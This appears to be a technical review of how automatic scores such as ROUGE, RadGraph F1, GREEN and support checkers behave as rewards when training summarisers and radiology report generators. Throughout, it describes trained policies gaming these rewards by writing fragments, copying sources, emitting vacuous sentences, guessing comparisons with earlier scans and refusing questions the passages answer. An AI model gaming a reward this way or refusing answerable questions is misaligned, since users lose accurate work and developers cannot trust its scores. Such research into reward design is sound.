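Carefully written references can still be better than the output of much newer models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human references with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. Crowdworkers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The human summaries were more informative and more faithful, but scored 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than the GPT and Claude models on a five-point scale for coherence. Rewarding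 a strong policy for resembling these references would therefore push it towards better content and slightly worse coherence.

The same study found that counting only the source article as evidence can penalise correct statements. On science news, the human references scored below the average model under this rule. Their scores recovered when the checkers could consult outside knowledge, because the writers had added correct explanations of technical terms.

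### What radiologists see and what they let pass

Radiologists often disagree even about the facts in a report. For *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 chest X-ray studies, with three reviewers for each study. They saw the original report and an AI-generated one without knowing which was which, and were told to ignore style and correct only the content. Of the errors they flagged, more than 80 per cent were identified by only one of the three reviewers. For one X-ray study, the first reviewer marked a minor error, the second marked a clinically significant omission and the third changed nothing.

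This disagreement is partly about what the image shows and partly about how serious an error must be before it needs correcting. A second reading can resolve some of it. When the three most senior radiologists re-examined every case in which a reviewer had flagged a critical error and decided by majority, the share of original reports with a critical error fell from 3.0 to 1.2 per cent. The individual reviewers found errors of any kind in about 15 per cent of original reports. All the reviewers were correcting an existing text, and radiologists who wrote their own reports from scratch might well differ more.

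Agreement also varies between studies. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists put generated reports in the same risk category 55 per cent of the time. Their weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.446. In *RadJEPA* (2026), agreement between two clinical annotators who graded 500 generated reports was 0.91. The studies used different reports and grading schemes. The higher figure shows that two people can apply one scheme consistently, but not that they would write the same report.

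An error in the reference can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist who wrote the reference overlooked a small nodule. An output that mentions the nodule loses marks for a false finding and one that omits it does not, so GRPO makes the correct report less likely. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, but this doesn't remove the error, because the missed finding lowers only the scores of outputs that report it. The subtraction would cancel an error that lowered every output's score by the same amount.

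The reward cannot expose such a fault, because a reference always matches itself perfectly. *RadRef* (2026) compared human and generated reports on the same images by having two radiologists independently mark false findings and omissions in both. A consensus reading, like the one by the three senior radiologists, can also correct references, but it takes several experts' time for each image. It helps less when a shadow is so faint that experts still disagree. In that case, a reference that expresses the uncertainty would be more accurate than one that presents either reading as certain.

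### Different styles for the same findings

Reporting style depends on institutional guidelines, departmental conventions and individual habits (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*). Some radiologists list every normal finding, while others write only that there is no acute abnormality.

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, tested how strongly such habits affect automatic scores. They had a language model rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, for example by condensing the normal findings, adding headings or replacing terms with near-synonyms. Thirteen radiologists checked samples of the results, and only 1.2 per cent of 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports differed in a way that could change a clinical decision. Because a model produced the variations, the experiment measures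 how sensitive the scores are to style, not how much style varies between real hospitals.

In one case, a generated report missed a granuloma, a small and usually harmless nodule, but correctly described the pleura as normal. GREEN, a score computed by a language model, gave the report 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a clinically equivalent reference that condensed the normal findings. The style of the reference also changed how models ranked. On MIMIC-CXR, a large public dataset, the model Libra beat the model CheXOne on RadCliQ-v1, a widely used composite score, under the original references but lost under six of the 12 rewrites of those references.

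Training on such a score would penalise a policy for correct reports whose style differs from the reference. The policy usually cannot tell from an image whether the radiologist who wrote the reference likes to list normal findings, so it would drift towards the style that scores best on average. This would raise its reward without making it better at reading images.

The choice of references can remove much of this problem. Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring against several clinically equivalent versions. A hospital that wants reports in its own house style can instead use references in that style, which makes it legitimate to penalise departures from it. Differences in the level of detail need more care. If the reference mentions a nodule in the right lung and the output places it in the right upper lobe, the reference can't be used to check the extra detail.

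### Comparisons with scans the model cannot see

Radiologists routinely compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. Sharma and colleagues give an example of a report stating that a "right apical pneumothorax has resolved", which no one could tell from the current image alone.

Such references can reward guessing. Suppose a correct comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 0.1, and making no comparison has no effect. If 60 per cent of the effusions in the training set are unchanged since the last scan, always writing "unchanged" adds 0.02 on average. The policy therefore learns to report comparisons it never made. Extra references would not help, because other radiologists with access to the earlier scans would mention the same changes.

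Developers can delete comparisons with past examinations from the reference reports, as Gundersen and colleagues did, or leave out the affected cases. For its clinician evaluation, *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023) excluded studies whose reference reports mentioned past examinations. Both choices make it fairer to judge generated reports against the references, but they also leave out information that clinicians need.

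The alternative is to give the model the earlier image and report. The chest X-ray model of Liu and colleagues scored higher with this information than without it. But a model can also copy the earlier report as a shortcut, because much of it still applies when little has changed. On the same test, GPT-5 and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored only slightly better than a baseline that resubmitted the earlier report word for word.

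## How automatic scores work and how well they match expert judgement

The reward function needs a procedure that compares each output with the chosen reference text and returns a number. Researchers built most of these procedures to rank report generators and summarisers on test sets, and developers later adopted them as rewards. Some compare words, some compare clinical facts, and the newest use a language model to list errors. In the effusion example, a useful procedure would score Version A, the correct paraphrase, higher than Version B, which has the fluid on the wrong side.

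### Comparing words

ROUGE-L depends on the longest word sequence that two texts share, and the sequence may have gaps. If that sequence has L words, the output has m words and the reference has n, then:

- precision = L ÷ m
- recall = L ÷ n
- ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (m + n), the harmonic mean of precision and recall (their F1 score)

Version B and the reference both have six words and share five of them in order, so B's ROUGE-L score is 10/12, or 0.83. Version A has 15 words and shares at most two in order with the reference ("left … no"), so it scores 4/21, or about 0.19. An even worse report that copied the reference but dropped the word "No" would score higher than both, at 10/11 or 0.91, despite reporting a pneumothorax that the patient does not have.

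BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that match, p₂ the share of its two-word phrases, and so on up to N, usually 2 or 4. The brevity penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − n/m) if it is shorter. In Version B, five of six words and three of five two-word phrases match, so BLEU with N = 2 is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. Version A shares three words with the reference but no two-word phrase, so it scores 0 unless the implementation adds a small constant.

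BERTScore replaces exact matching with similarity of meaning. A pretrained language model turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. BERTScore finds each output token's highest cosine similarity with any reference token, then averages these values to get the precision. Matching each reference token against the output in the same way gives the recall, and the harmonic mean of the two is the score. Version A now earns partial credit for "fluid" where the reference has "effusion". But "left" and "right" occur in nearly the same contexts, so their embeddings tend to be close. If their similarity were 0.9 and the other five words matched perfectly, Version B would score 0.98. The exact value depends on the implementation. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package that collects radiology scores, reports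 that earlier studies used different language models and different numbers of layers, and that only some rescaled the result.

### Comparing clinical facts

CheXbert is a classifier that takes a report and decides whether it describes each of 14 observations, such as pleural effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. Running it on the output and the reference gives two lists of labels. With TP for the positive labels that both lists contain, FP for those only in the output's list and FN for those only in the reference's, the score is:

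F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

The labels don't record the side or size of an effusion, so Version B gets the same labels as the reference and a perfect score of 1, as would a report of a massive effusion. Version A also scores 1 if the classifier recognises "fluid at the left base" as an effusion, and 0 if it doesn't. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, used this F1 score as a reward and later added BLEU with a small weight to keep the wording close to the reference.

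RadGraph F1 uses a finer representation, a graph that an extraction model builds from each report. The nodes are clinical entities, such as "effusion" or "pleural", and the edges are relations between them. According to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, two nodes match if they have the same text and type, and two edges match if they have the same endpoints and relation type. The score is the average of the node F1 and the edge F1. Because the type of a finding records whether it is present or absent, dropping "No" before "pneumothorax" would prevent a match.

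Suppose the extractor finds five entities in the reference: small, left, pleural, effusion and an absent pneumothorax. Three relations connect them: "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural". Version B matches four of the five entities and two of the three relations, so it scores (0.80 + 0.67) ÷ 2, or about 0.73. RadGraph therefore lowers the score for naming the wrong side, which CheXbert cannot do. Version A matches only "left" and "pleural" and none of the relations, so it scores about 0.17 if the extractor finds seven entities in it. The correct report still scores far below the wrong one because matching requires the same words.

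The extractor also makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a study of a chest X-ray model, reports that the extractor has an F1 of about 0.73 to 0.82 on reports it was not trained on. An exact copy of the reference still scores 1 because the extractor repeats its mistakes on identical text, but a faithful paraphrase can score lower because the extractor may make different mistakes on it.

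RadCliQ combines several scores with weights fitted to radiologists' error counts. An early version used two, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

A lower RadCliQ score is better, so developers who use it as a reward reverse its sign. The formula accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in the counts. It also rewards phrasing that has no clinical value, since raising BLEU by one standard deviation lowers the predicted number of errors by more than half an error, even if the improvement comes only from copying the reference's phrasing. Xu and colleagues list BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a CheXbert similarity measure as the parts of the later version of RadCliQ, while Gundersen and colleagues leave out BLEU.

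### Asking a model to find the errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to compare two reports and explain their differences. The model counts the findings that match and sorts the errors into six categories: false findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, comparisons that the reference lacks and comparisons that the output lacks. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. The score is:

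GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

If nothing matches, the score is 0. A judge model that interprets both texts correctly would match both findings in Version A, for a score of 1. In Version B it would match the absent pneumothorax and count one wrong location, for a score of 0.5. If it counted the wrong location as two errors, a false right effusion and a missed left one, the score would be 0.33. A report that said only "No pneumothorax" would also score 0.5, so GREEN penalises leaving out the effusion as much as putting it on the wrong side.

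GREEN was trained on 100,000 pairs of reports annotated by GPT-4. Five methods each produced a fifth of the pairs: random pairing, removing and shuffling sentences, running a report generator, finding the most similar existing report, and altering entities that RadGraph had identified. GREEN takes about a second per report when scoring in batches on one high-end GPU. Each step of Gundersen and colleagues' chest X-ray training produced 4,096 reports, which would take a single GPU more than an hour to score.

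CheXprompt gives a GPT model a similar task, with nearly the same six categories, and reports the number of errors. Liu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 and included it in their training reward. An ideal judge would find no errors in Version A and one in Version B.

The corresponding tool for summaries is an entailment or support checker, which splits the summary into sentences or smaller claims and estimates whether the source supports each one, contradicts it or does not address it. The support score is the fraction of sentences or claims judged supported. This score needs no reference summary, but it ignores omissions, so a summary consisting of one trivial sentence that the source supports gets a perfect score.

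With a reference, a checker can work in both directions. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, tested a commercial model, Jev, that returns a probability for each of the three outcomes. Their discrepancy score adds two sums:

- for every statement in the output, the probability that the reference contradicts it or does not address it
- for every statement in the reference, the probability that the output does not address it

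Version B's claim of a right effusion adds about 1 to the first sum. The reference's left effusion adds another 1 to the second sum if the checker classifies it as unaddressed by B, and nothing if the checker classifies it as contradicted. For summaries, the second sum needs a list of points worth including. The full article can't serve as that list, because a summary should leave most of it out.

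| Score | Version A (correct) | Version B (wrong side) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| BLEU (N = 2) | 0 | 0.71 |
| CheXbert F1 | 1, or 0 if the classifier misses the paraphrase | 1 |
| RadGraph F1 | about 0.17 | about 0.73 |
| GREEN, ideal judge | 1 | 0.5 or 0.33 |
| CheXprompt errors, ideal judge (lower is better) | 0 | 1 |
| Two-way discrepancy, ideal checker (lower is better) | 0 | 1 or 2 |

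Only the last three rows put A clearly ahead, and they assume a judge that makes no mistakes.

### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

Most validation studies report Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of report pairs that the score and the experts rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means they agree on 80 per cent of pairs, and a tau of 0 is what chance would give. In the figures below, positive values mean that better scores go with fewer errors or higher ratings.

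The most widely used test is ReXVal, a dataset from 2023. Six board-certified radiologists compared 200 candidate reports with the references for 50 chest X-ray studies and counted errors in the six categories that GREEN later adopted. The candidates came from a large archive of human-written reports, not from report generators. For each reference, the researchers chose the best match according to each of four scores (BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1). They then fitted the early RadCliQ to the radiologists' error counts. Its tau on the same 200 reports was 0.52, against 0.50 for BERTScore, so combining scores gained little even on the data used to set the weights.

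Ostmeier and colleagues used ReXVal to compare GREEN with the older scores. GREEN had a tau of 0.63 with the radiologists' total error count, ahead of the later RadCliQ at 0.61, ROUGE-L at 0.56, BERTScore at 0.49 and BLEU at 0.35. The paper gives RadGraph F1 as 0.57 in one place and 0.47 in another. AlignScore and QAFactEval, two factuality checkers from outside radiology, reached only 0.32. The plain number of errors listed by GREEN's model had a higher tau than the GREEN score, at 0.79, which makes sense because the radiologists had also counted errors.

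ReXVal is an imperfect standard. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated how well ReXVal's six radiologists agreed with one another. For clinically significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the error category and the group of reports. For insignificant errors, it never exceeded 0.33 and was sometimes slightly negative.

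Ostmeier and colleagues also tested GREEN against radiologists' preferences. Two radiologists looked at 100 X-rays and chose the better of two machine-written reports for each. Where they agreed, GREEN gave the higher score to their chosen report 62 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 75 per cent), so it may have done no better than chance.

Newer datasets use model-generated reports. For RadEvalX, two radiologists agreed on error counts for 100 reports by one model. For *RadEval*, board-certified radiologists annotated 624 reports by three more recent models, with three reports for each of 208 studies. Huang and colleagues calculated tau between automatic scores and the total number of errors on both datasets.

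| Score | ReXVal (200 reports) | RadEvalX (100 reports) | RadEval (624 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Number of findings in both reports | – | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Jev, two-way discrepancy | – | 0.57 | 0.40 |

On the largest dataset, counting the findings in the two reports, without checking whether any are correct, predicts the number of errors better than GREEN or RadCliQ does. This works because a longer report has more room for errors. But a long report can contain many errors and still be mostly right, so part of GREEN's low figure comes from comparing a proportion with a count.

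Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, found the same effect with a single judge model. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the GREEN instructions and scored its answers in two ways, as an error count and as the GREEN proportion. On *RadEval*, where the experts had counted errors, the error count agreed better with the experts, with a tau of 0.56 against 0.33 for the proportion. On RaTE-Eval, where experts had given each report an overall mark from 0 to 5, the proportion agreed better, with 0.42 against 0.20. A high correlation may therefore mean only that the score and the experts used the same kind of scale.

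The best-known comparison for summaries is SummEval (2020). Three experts and five crowdworkers rated summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Most automatic scores agreed with the experts least on coherence, as expected of scores based on matching words, not on how sentences fit together. Huang and colleagues point out that SummEval also lists output length among its simple comparison features.

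### Serious errors that barely lower a score

A score can correlate with expert judgement overall and still fail to detect one kind of mistake. Xu and colleagues broke down the clinically significant errors in *RadEval* by category, comparing only reports on the same study. Several scores tracked missed findings, with a tau of 0.50 for CheXbert and 0.25 for GREEN. No score had a correlation distinguishable from zero for false findings, wrong locations (which include Version B's error) or wrong severities.

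Li and colleagues tested such errors by using a language model to rewrite reference reports with one change each. Clinicians checked all 400 pairs. In the ten pairs where the change introduced a clinically significant location error, the rewritten reports still scored 99.9 out of 100 on CheXbert, 99.5 on BERTScore, 94.2 on ROUGE-L and 90.5 on RadGraph F1. Of the scores designed for radiology, GREEN fell furthest, to 66.6, while the general factuality checker AlignScore fell to 50.9. RadGraph F1 is higher here than in the effusion example because these reports were longer and otherwise unchanged.

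Averaged over all kinds of change, GREEN scored the harmful rewrites 74.3 and the harmless ones 74.8. The similar averages may not mean that GREEN can't tell them apart, because the researchers kept most of the surrounding text in the harmful pairs but cut much of it from the harmless ones, so a harmless change made up more of the text. The location result doesn't depend on this comparison.

Judge models also miscount errors. Bologna and colleagues inserted one, two or three errors into reports and asked several judges to count them. The judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions whenever there was more than one. If these counts were used as a penalty, a policy that left out three findings would be penalised for fewer than three, which would favour short reports. On real reports, most judges also counted too many errors when experts had found fewer than six and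 too few when experts had found more, which narrowed the gap in error counts between good and terrible reports.

More elaborate judges were not reliably better. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its tau on RaTE-Eval from 0.45 to 0.20. An open model fine-tuned on RaTE-Eval's training data gave the best result on that dataset, 0.58, but reached only 0.19 on *RadEval*.

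Support checkers can be good at recognising false statements. Huang and colleagues ran a separate test of Jev on 19,513 sentences, some with deliberately inserted errors. Jev rated a randomly chosen faulty sentence as less well supported than a randomly chosen sound one 98 per cent of the time, both for sentences that changed a location and for those that wrongly denied a finding. But it flagged only 0.3 per cent of the sentences with inserted repetition, which is reasonable for a check on facts because repeating a true statement doesn't make it false. A reward based only on such a checker would do little to stop a policy from repeating itself.

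A judge's answers can also vary between runs. RadMatch, a method that matches the findings in two reports one by one, agreed with the experts more closely than Jev on a shared set of 200 reports. But with its default random sampling, it gave the same score in all five runs for only 10 per cent of 50 report pairs. Turning off the sampling raised this to 82 per cent. GRPO magnifies such variation when a policy's outputs are nearly equal in quality.

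### Why agreement on ordinary outputs does not carry over to training

GRPO compares outputs written for the same input, whereas most of the correlations above also compare reports on different patients. A score can correlate well with errors across patients just by tracking how complicated each case is, because complicated cases produce more errors. When Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same study, GREEN had the highest correlation with significant errors, at 0.195. Excluding ties, it ranked the better report higher in about 60 per cent of pairs. The three reports on each study came from three different models, so they probably differed more than several outputs from one policy would.

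The more basic difficulty is that training changes the outputs. In ordinary reports, a score can match expert judgement by measuring something that only correlates with quality. For example, CheXbert's labels don't record which side an effusion is on, but they may still predict whether a report names the correct side, because a model that detects an effusion has usually learned enough from the image to name its side. A reward based on those labels is the same whether the side is right or wrong, so it does nothing to preserve the correlation that made the score look valid.

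GREEN's score can also rise while a serious error remains. Suppose a report has three matched findings and puts the effusion on the wrong side, so it scores 3/4, or 0.75. If the policy adds six normal findings that the reference also lists, the score rises to 9/10, or 0.90, though the effusion is still on the wrong side. Correcting the side in the original report would raise the score to 1, but a policy that cannot yet tell the sides apart on an image can learn to list normal findings much sooner. If few reports in the validation set combined a serious error with a long list of normal findings, a good correlation there would be weak evidence that GREEN scores such reports well.

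Scores can lose their validity even without training against them. BERTScore had the highest correlation of the four individual scores in the original ReXVal experiment, where every candidate was a human-written report that closely matched the reference. The same researchers then scored the output of real report generators. BLEU and RadGraph F1 ranked every generator above a baseline that picked a human-written report at random without looking at the image, but BERTScore and CheXbert similarity failed to do so. The scores' much lower correlations on *RadEval* are consistent with this, although that dataset also used different radiologists and covers different sections of the report.

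Training can weaken a score's agreement with experts more than a change of dataset can, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. A pattern that the scorer overrates hardly affects a correlation calculated on a few hundred reports if it appears in one output in a thousand, but training can make it common. When Gundersen and colleagues used RadGraph F1 as the only reward, for instance, the policy learned to write very short reports, and no other score improved. A more relevant validation would have experts compare several reports on the same image, written by a policy already trained on the score, and repeat the comparison as training continued.

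## Training experiments on summaries and source-based answers

For almost a decade, researchers have trained summarisers on automatic scores and had people rate the results. Early experiments used ROUGE as the reward. Later ones based the reward on questions, entailment or support from the source. Some of the newest score a summary by what a second model can do with it.

### ROUGE as a reward

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older and much smaller kind of language model, to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, using ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network generated one summary by random sampling and another by always choosing the most probable next word. The update made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than the other summary and less likely if it scored lower. The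 second summary's score was the baseline, as the group average is in GRPO.

The experiment compared a supervised model with two models trained further from it, one on the reward alone and one on a mixture of the reward and the supervised objective. Five crowdworkers rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
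| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken sentences. Its summary of an article about a Formula 1 race ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", yet scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the other two models' summaries.

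The formula for ROUGE-L helps explain the fragments. Adding a word to a summary raises the expected score if the word's chance of extending the shared sequence is greater than half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, a 20 per cent chance is enough, and a common word such as "in" or "and" may well meet that threshold. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word phrases, was no better as a reward. Training on it produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

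The supervised objective counteracts this by making text unlike the reference summaries less probable, but it did not make the summaries accurate. In the Formula 1 example, the mixed model's summary confused one driver with another's team-mate. The crowdworkers did not rate accuracy separately.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, found an even larger drop in readability with a different network. Training on ROUGE-L raised the ROUGE-L score from 37.4 to 41.6, but readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10. The summaries often began sensibly but became meaningless. Scialom and colleagues say they trained all their reinforced models on a mixed objective, so adding some supervised loss does not guarantee readable text.

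### Questions and entailment as rewards

Scialom and colleagues wanted a reward that depended less on wording. Their method hides a name, such as that of a person or company, in a sentence of the article and uses a question-answering model to recover it from the summary. This gives two scores, neither of which needs a reference summary. One measures how closely the model's answer matches the hidden name, and the other is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

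They combined the two scores with ROUGE-L, using weights fitted to the crowdworkers' ratings from the 2017 experiment. Training on this sum raised relevance from 5.82 to 6.21 and left readability almost unchanged at 6.96. With equal weights, relevance was 6.34 but readability was only 5.94. Both trained models scored about 136.4 under the fitted weights, so the combined score did not reflect the one-point difference in their readability, even though it was fitted to human ratings.

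Questions about names also miss some errors. If a summary reported that a president had accepted a bailout he rejected, a question asking which airline needed the bailout could still be answered correctly.

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, modified the ROUGE reward to give more weight to words that a classifier considered important. They trained the classifier on a reading-comprehension dataset, treating the words in answers to people's questions as important. They also added an entailment reward, the average probability that the reference summary implies each sentence of the output. Training alternated between the two rewards from one batch of articles to the next, to avoid having to choose weights for a combined reward. But the updates still accumulate, so a reward that varies more between outputs can have more influence,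 much as if it had a larger weight.

Very short sentences earned misleadingly high entailment scores, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the score by the length of the output divided by the length of the reference. This creates an incentive to pad the output. An output as long as the reference with an average entailment of 0.7 scores 0.7, while one twice as long with an average of 0.4 scores 0.8. In their experiments, the mixed objective and the alternating ROUGE reward worked against padding.

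The combined rewards improved ROUGE-L from 36.1 to 37.1. Crowdworkers also compared summaries of 100 articles with those of an earlier supervised system. They found the new summaries more relevant in 55 cases and less relevant in 34, and results for readability were similar. Because the earlier system came from another research group, this comparison does not show how much the new rewards helped beyond using ROUGE alone as the reward.

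In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment reward that checked summaries against the source article, without a reference summary. They warned that greater consistency may make summaries less informative or lead them to copy more from the source. Saying less and copying more are both easy ways to avoid unsupported statements. A later question-answering experiment measured in detail the extent to which a policy does each.

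### How copying raises a support score

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions in several sentences, using only retrieved passages. The reward was the support score, measured sentence by sentence against the passages.

They counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of at least five words that also occurs in the passages. A sentence was copied if at least half its words were, and authored otherwise. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which a share ρ is copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker supports and s_a the share of authored ones. The number of supported sentences is then nρs_c + n(1 − ρ)s_a, and dividing by n gives the reward:

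R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than sentences the policy writes itself, the policy can raise its expected reward by copying more, even if it gets no better at writing accurate sentences. On ASQA, a set of questions that need answers of several sentences, the checker marked as supported 95.8 per cent of the sentences that the model Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7 per cent of those it wrote itself. At these rates, increasing the copied share from 20 to 80 per cent raises the expected reward from 0.87 to 0.94.

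The checker's preference for copied sentences is partly justified. In a dataset of answers labelled by people, 1.9 per cent of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2 per cent of authored ones. A reader who cares only about accuracy might therefore welcome some copying, but the trained policy also stops writing some useful content.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Support score (%) | Copied words (%) | Length (words) | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
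|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Exact match, a held-out measure, is the share of a question's known short answers that appear in the output. Under plain GRPO, it fell by 18 points while the support score nearly reached its maximum. By the end of training, 81 per cent of the answers contained no authored sentence.

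Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another developer, instead stopped copying almost entirely and settled on a few empty sentences, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." This policy had a support score of 99.8 per cent but an exact match of only 0.5 per cent, and it would have passed a test that checked only for copying.

### Penalties that move the shortcut

Pham and colleagues found that a KL penalty kept the share of copied words in Qwen3.5-9B's answers close to its starting level. But refusals more than doubled, the answers became shorter, and the share of vacuous sentences rose from 21.5 to 28.5 per cent. They called a supported authored sentence vacuous if the checker would also accept it given only the question.

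They argue that changing the strength of the KL penalty would not remove the problem. With a KL coefficient β, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(R/β), where R is the reward. At any β, a higher support score makes an answer more likely, whether its sentences are informative, copied or empty.

The copy penalty reduced the reward slightly, in proportion to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set its size so that a copied sentence would receive no more reward, on average, than one the model wrote itself. The policy stopped copying and began to decline questions, often with a single sentence stating that the passages did not contain the answer. For this model and three others, across five datasets, 47 per cent of such refusals were to questions that the passages answered fully or in part.

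A further experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of existing answers, one marked as better. Marking the answer with the higher support score as better raised the copied share of words from 38.8 to 44.9 per cent, even when the two answers in each pair copied almost equally. The increase in copying therefore does not depend on GRPO.

### Credit for individual sentences

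GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied from the source, and another has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence. If the reward is the share of supported sentences, the first answer scores 1 and the second 2/3. Training then makes the whole first answer more likely, including the copied sentence, and makes the two supported sentences in the second answer less likely.

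To prevent this, Pham and colleagues devised Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. Otherwise its credit depends on the probability p that the checker assigns to its being supported:

credit = 1 − ln p ÷ ln 0.5, for p above 0.5

A probability of 0.6 gives a credit of 0.26 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.85, so the policy gains from writing sentences that the checker accepts with more confidence. The method then calculates each sentence's advantage by comparing its credit with the credits of all sentences in the group of answers. If the checker is certain about every supported sentence in the example, the advantages are as follows.

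| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with sentence credit |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| First answer, two sound authored | +1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, two sound authored | −1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

Pham and colleagues tested the method on four models and five datasets, for a total of 20 settings. A judge model not used in training assessed the authored sentences, and the share it found unsupported fell by a median of 38 per cent. A separate checker found 46 per cent more supported authored sentences per answer. In every setting, the models copied less, wrote fewer vacuous sentences and refused less often after training. On ASQA, Qwen3.5-9B's exact-match score barely changed, at 44.9 per cent.

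Human annotators confirmed the gain in accuracy for one model and dataset. In 250 pairs of authored sentences from Llama-3.1-8B, they found 33.2 per cent unsupported before training and 24.8 per cent after. The evidence that whole answers improved is weaker. Annotators preferred the new answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the old one in 12, with the rest tied, and two judge models rated old and new answers about equal. Ordinary training on the support score with a KL penalty did worse on whole answers. It raised the average support score from 83.5 to 92.7 per cent, but both judge models preferred the untrained model's answers.

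Comparing sentences instead of whole answers was not enough by itself. When Pham and colleagues kept the sentence comparison but removed the tests for copying and vacuity, the models copied more than before training in every setting. Each test can still miss things. A close paraphrase counts as authored, and the checkers more readily accept sentences that stay near the wording of the passages. Models trained with the tests did not exploit this much, since they wrote fewer near-copies in 17 of the 20 settings, but a longer run or a larger model might exploit it more.

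The method also gives no credit for a justified refusal. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined, and the judge usually preferred the original refusal to the new answer. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and each competing method had only one training run per model.

### What carries over to summaries

The decomposition of the support score applies directly to summaries, with the source article in place of the retrieved passages. It requires only that a checker accept copied sentences more often than authored ones. Copying may be harder to notice in a summary, because almost any sentence from the article is on topic, whereas in question answering a copied sentence that does not answer the question is an obvious failure. On the dataset Paulus and colleagues used, taking an article's first three sentences scored 35.5 on ROUGE-L,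 the same as their supervised model. A good support checker would also accept nearly all of those sentences.

Copying is sometimes appropriate, however. A news summary can reasonably reuse a clear opening sentence, and a clinical summary should repeat a drug dose exactly. Pham and colleagues note that a plain support score already suits applications that call for verbatim quotation. Denying credit for every copied sentence would suit a summariser that has to combine or simplify its source.

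The vacuity test is harder to apply to summaries, which usually have no question to test a sentence against. A designer could use the headline instead and credit a sentence only if it adds something to the headline, but these experiments did not test that. Length is also more ambiguous. Shrinking an answer from 74 words to 14 is plainly a loss when the known answers disappear from it, but a summary should be short. Like the plain support score, sentence credit does not penalise omissions, so a reward for summaries would still need a measure of completeness.

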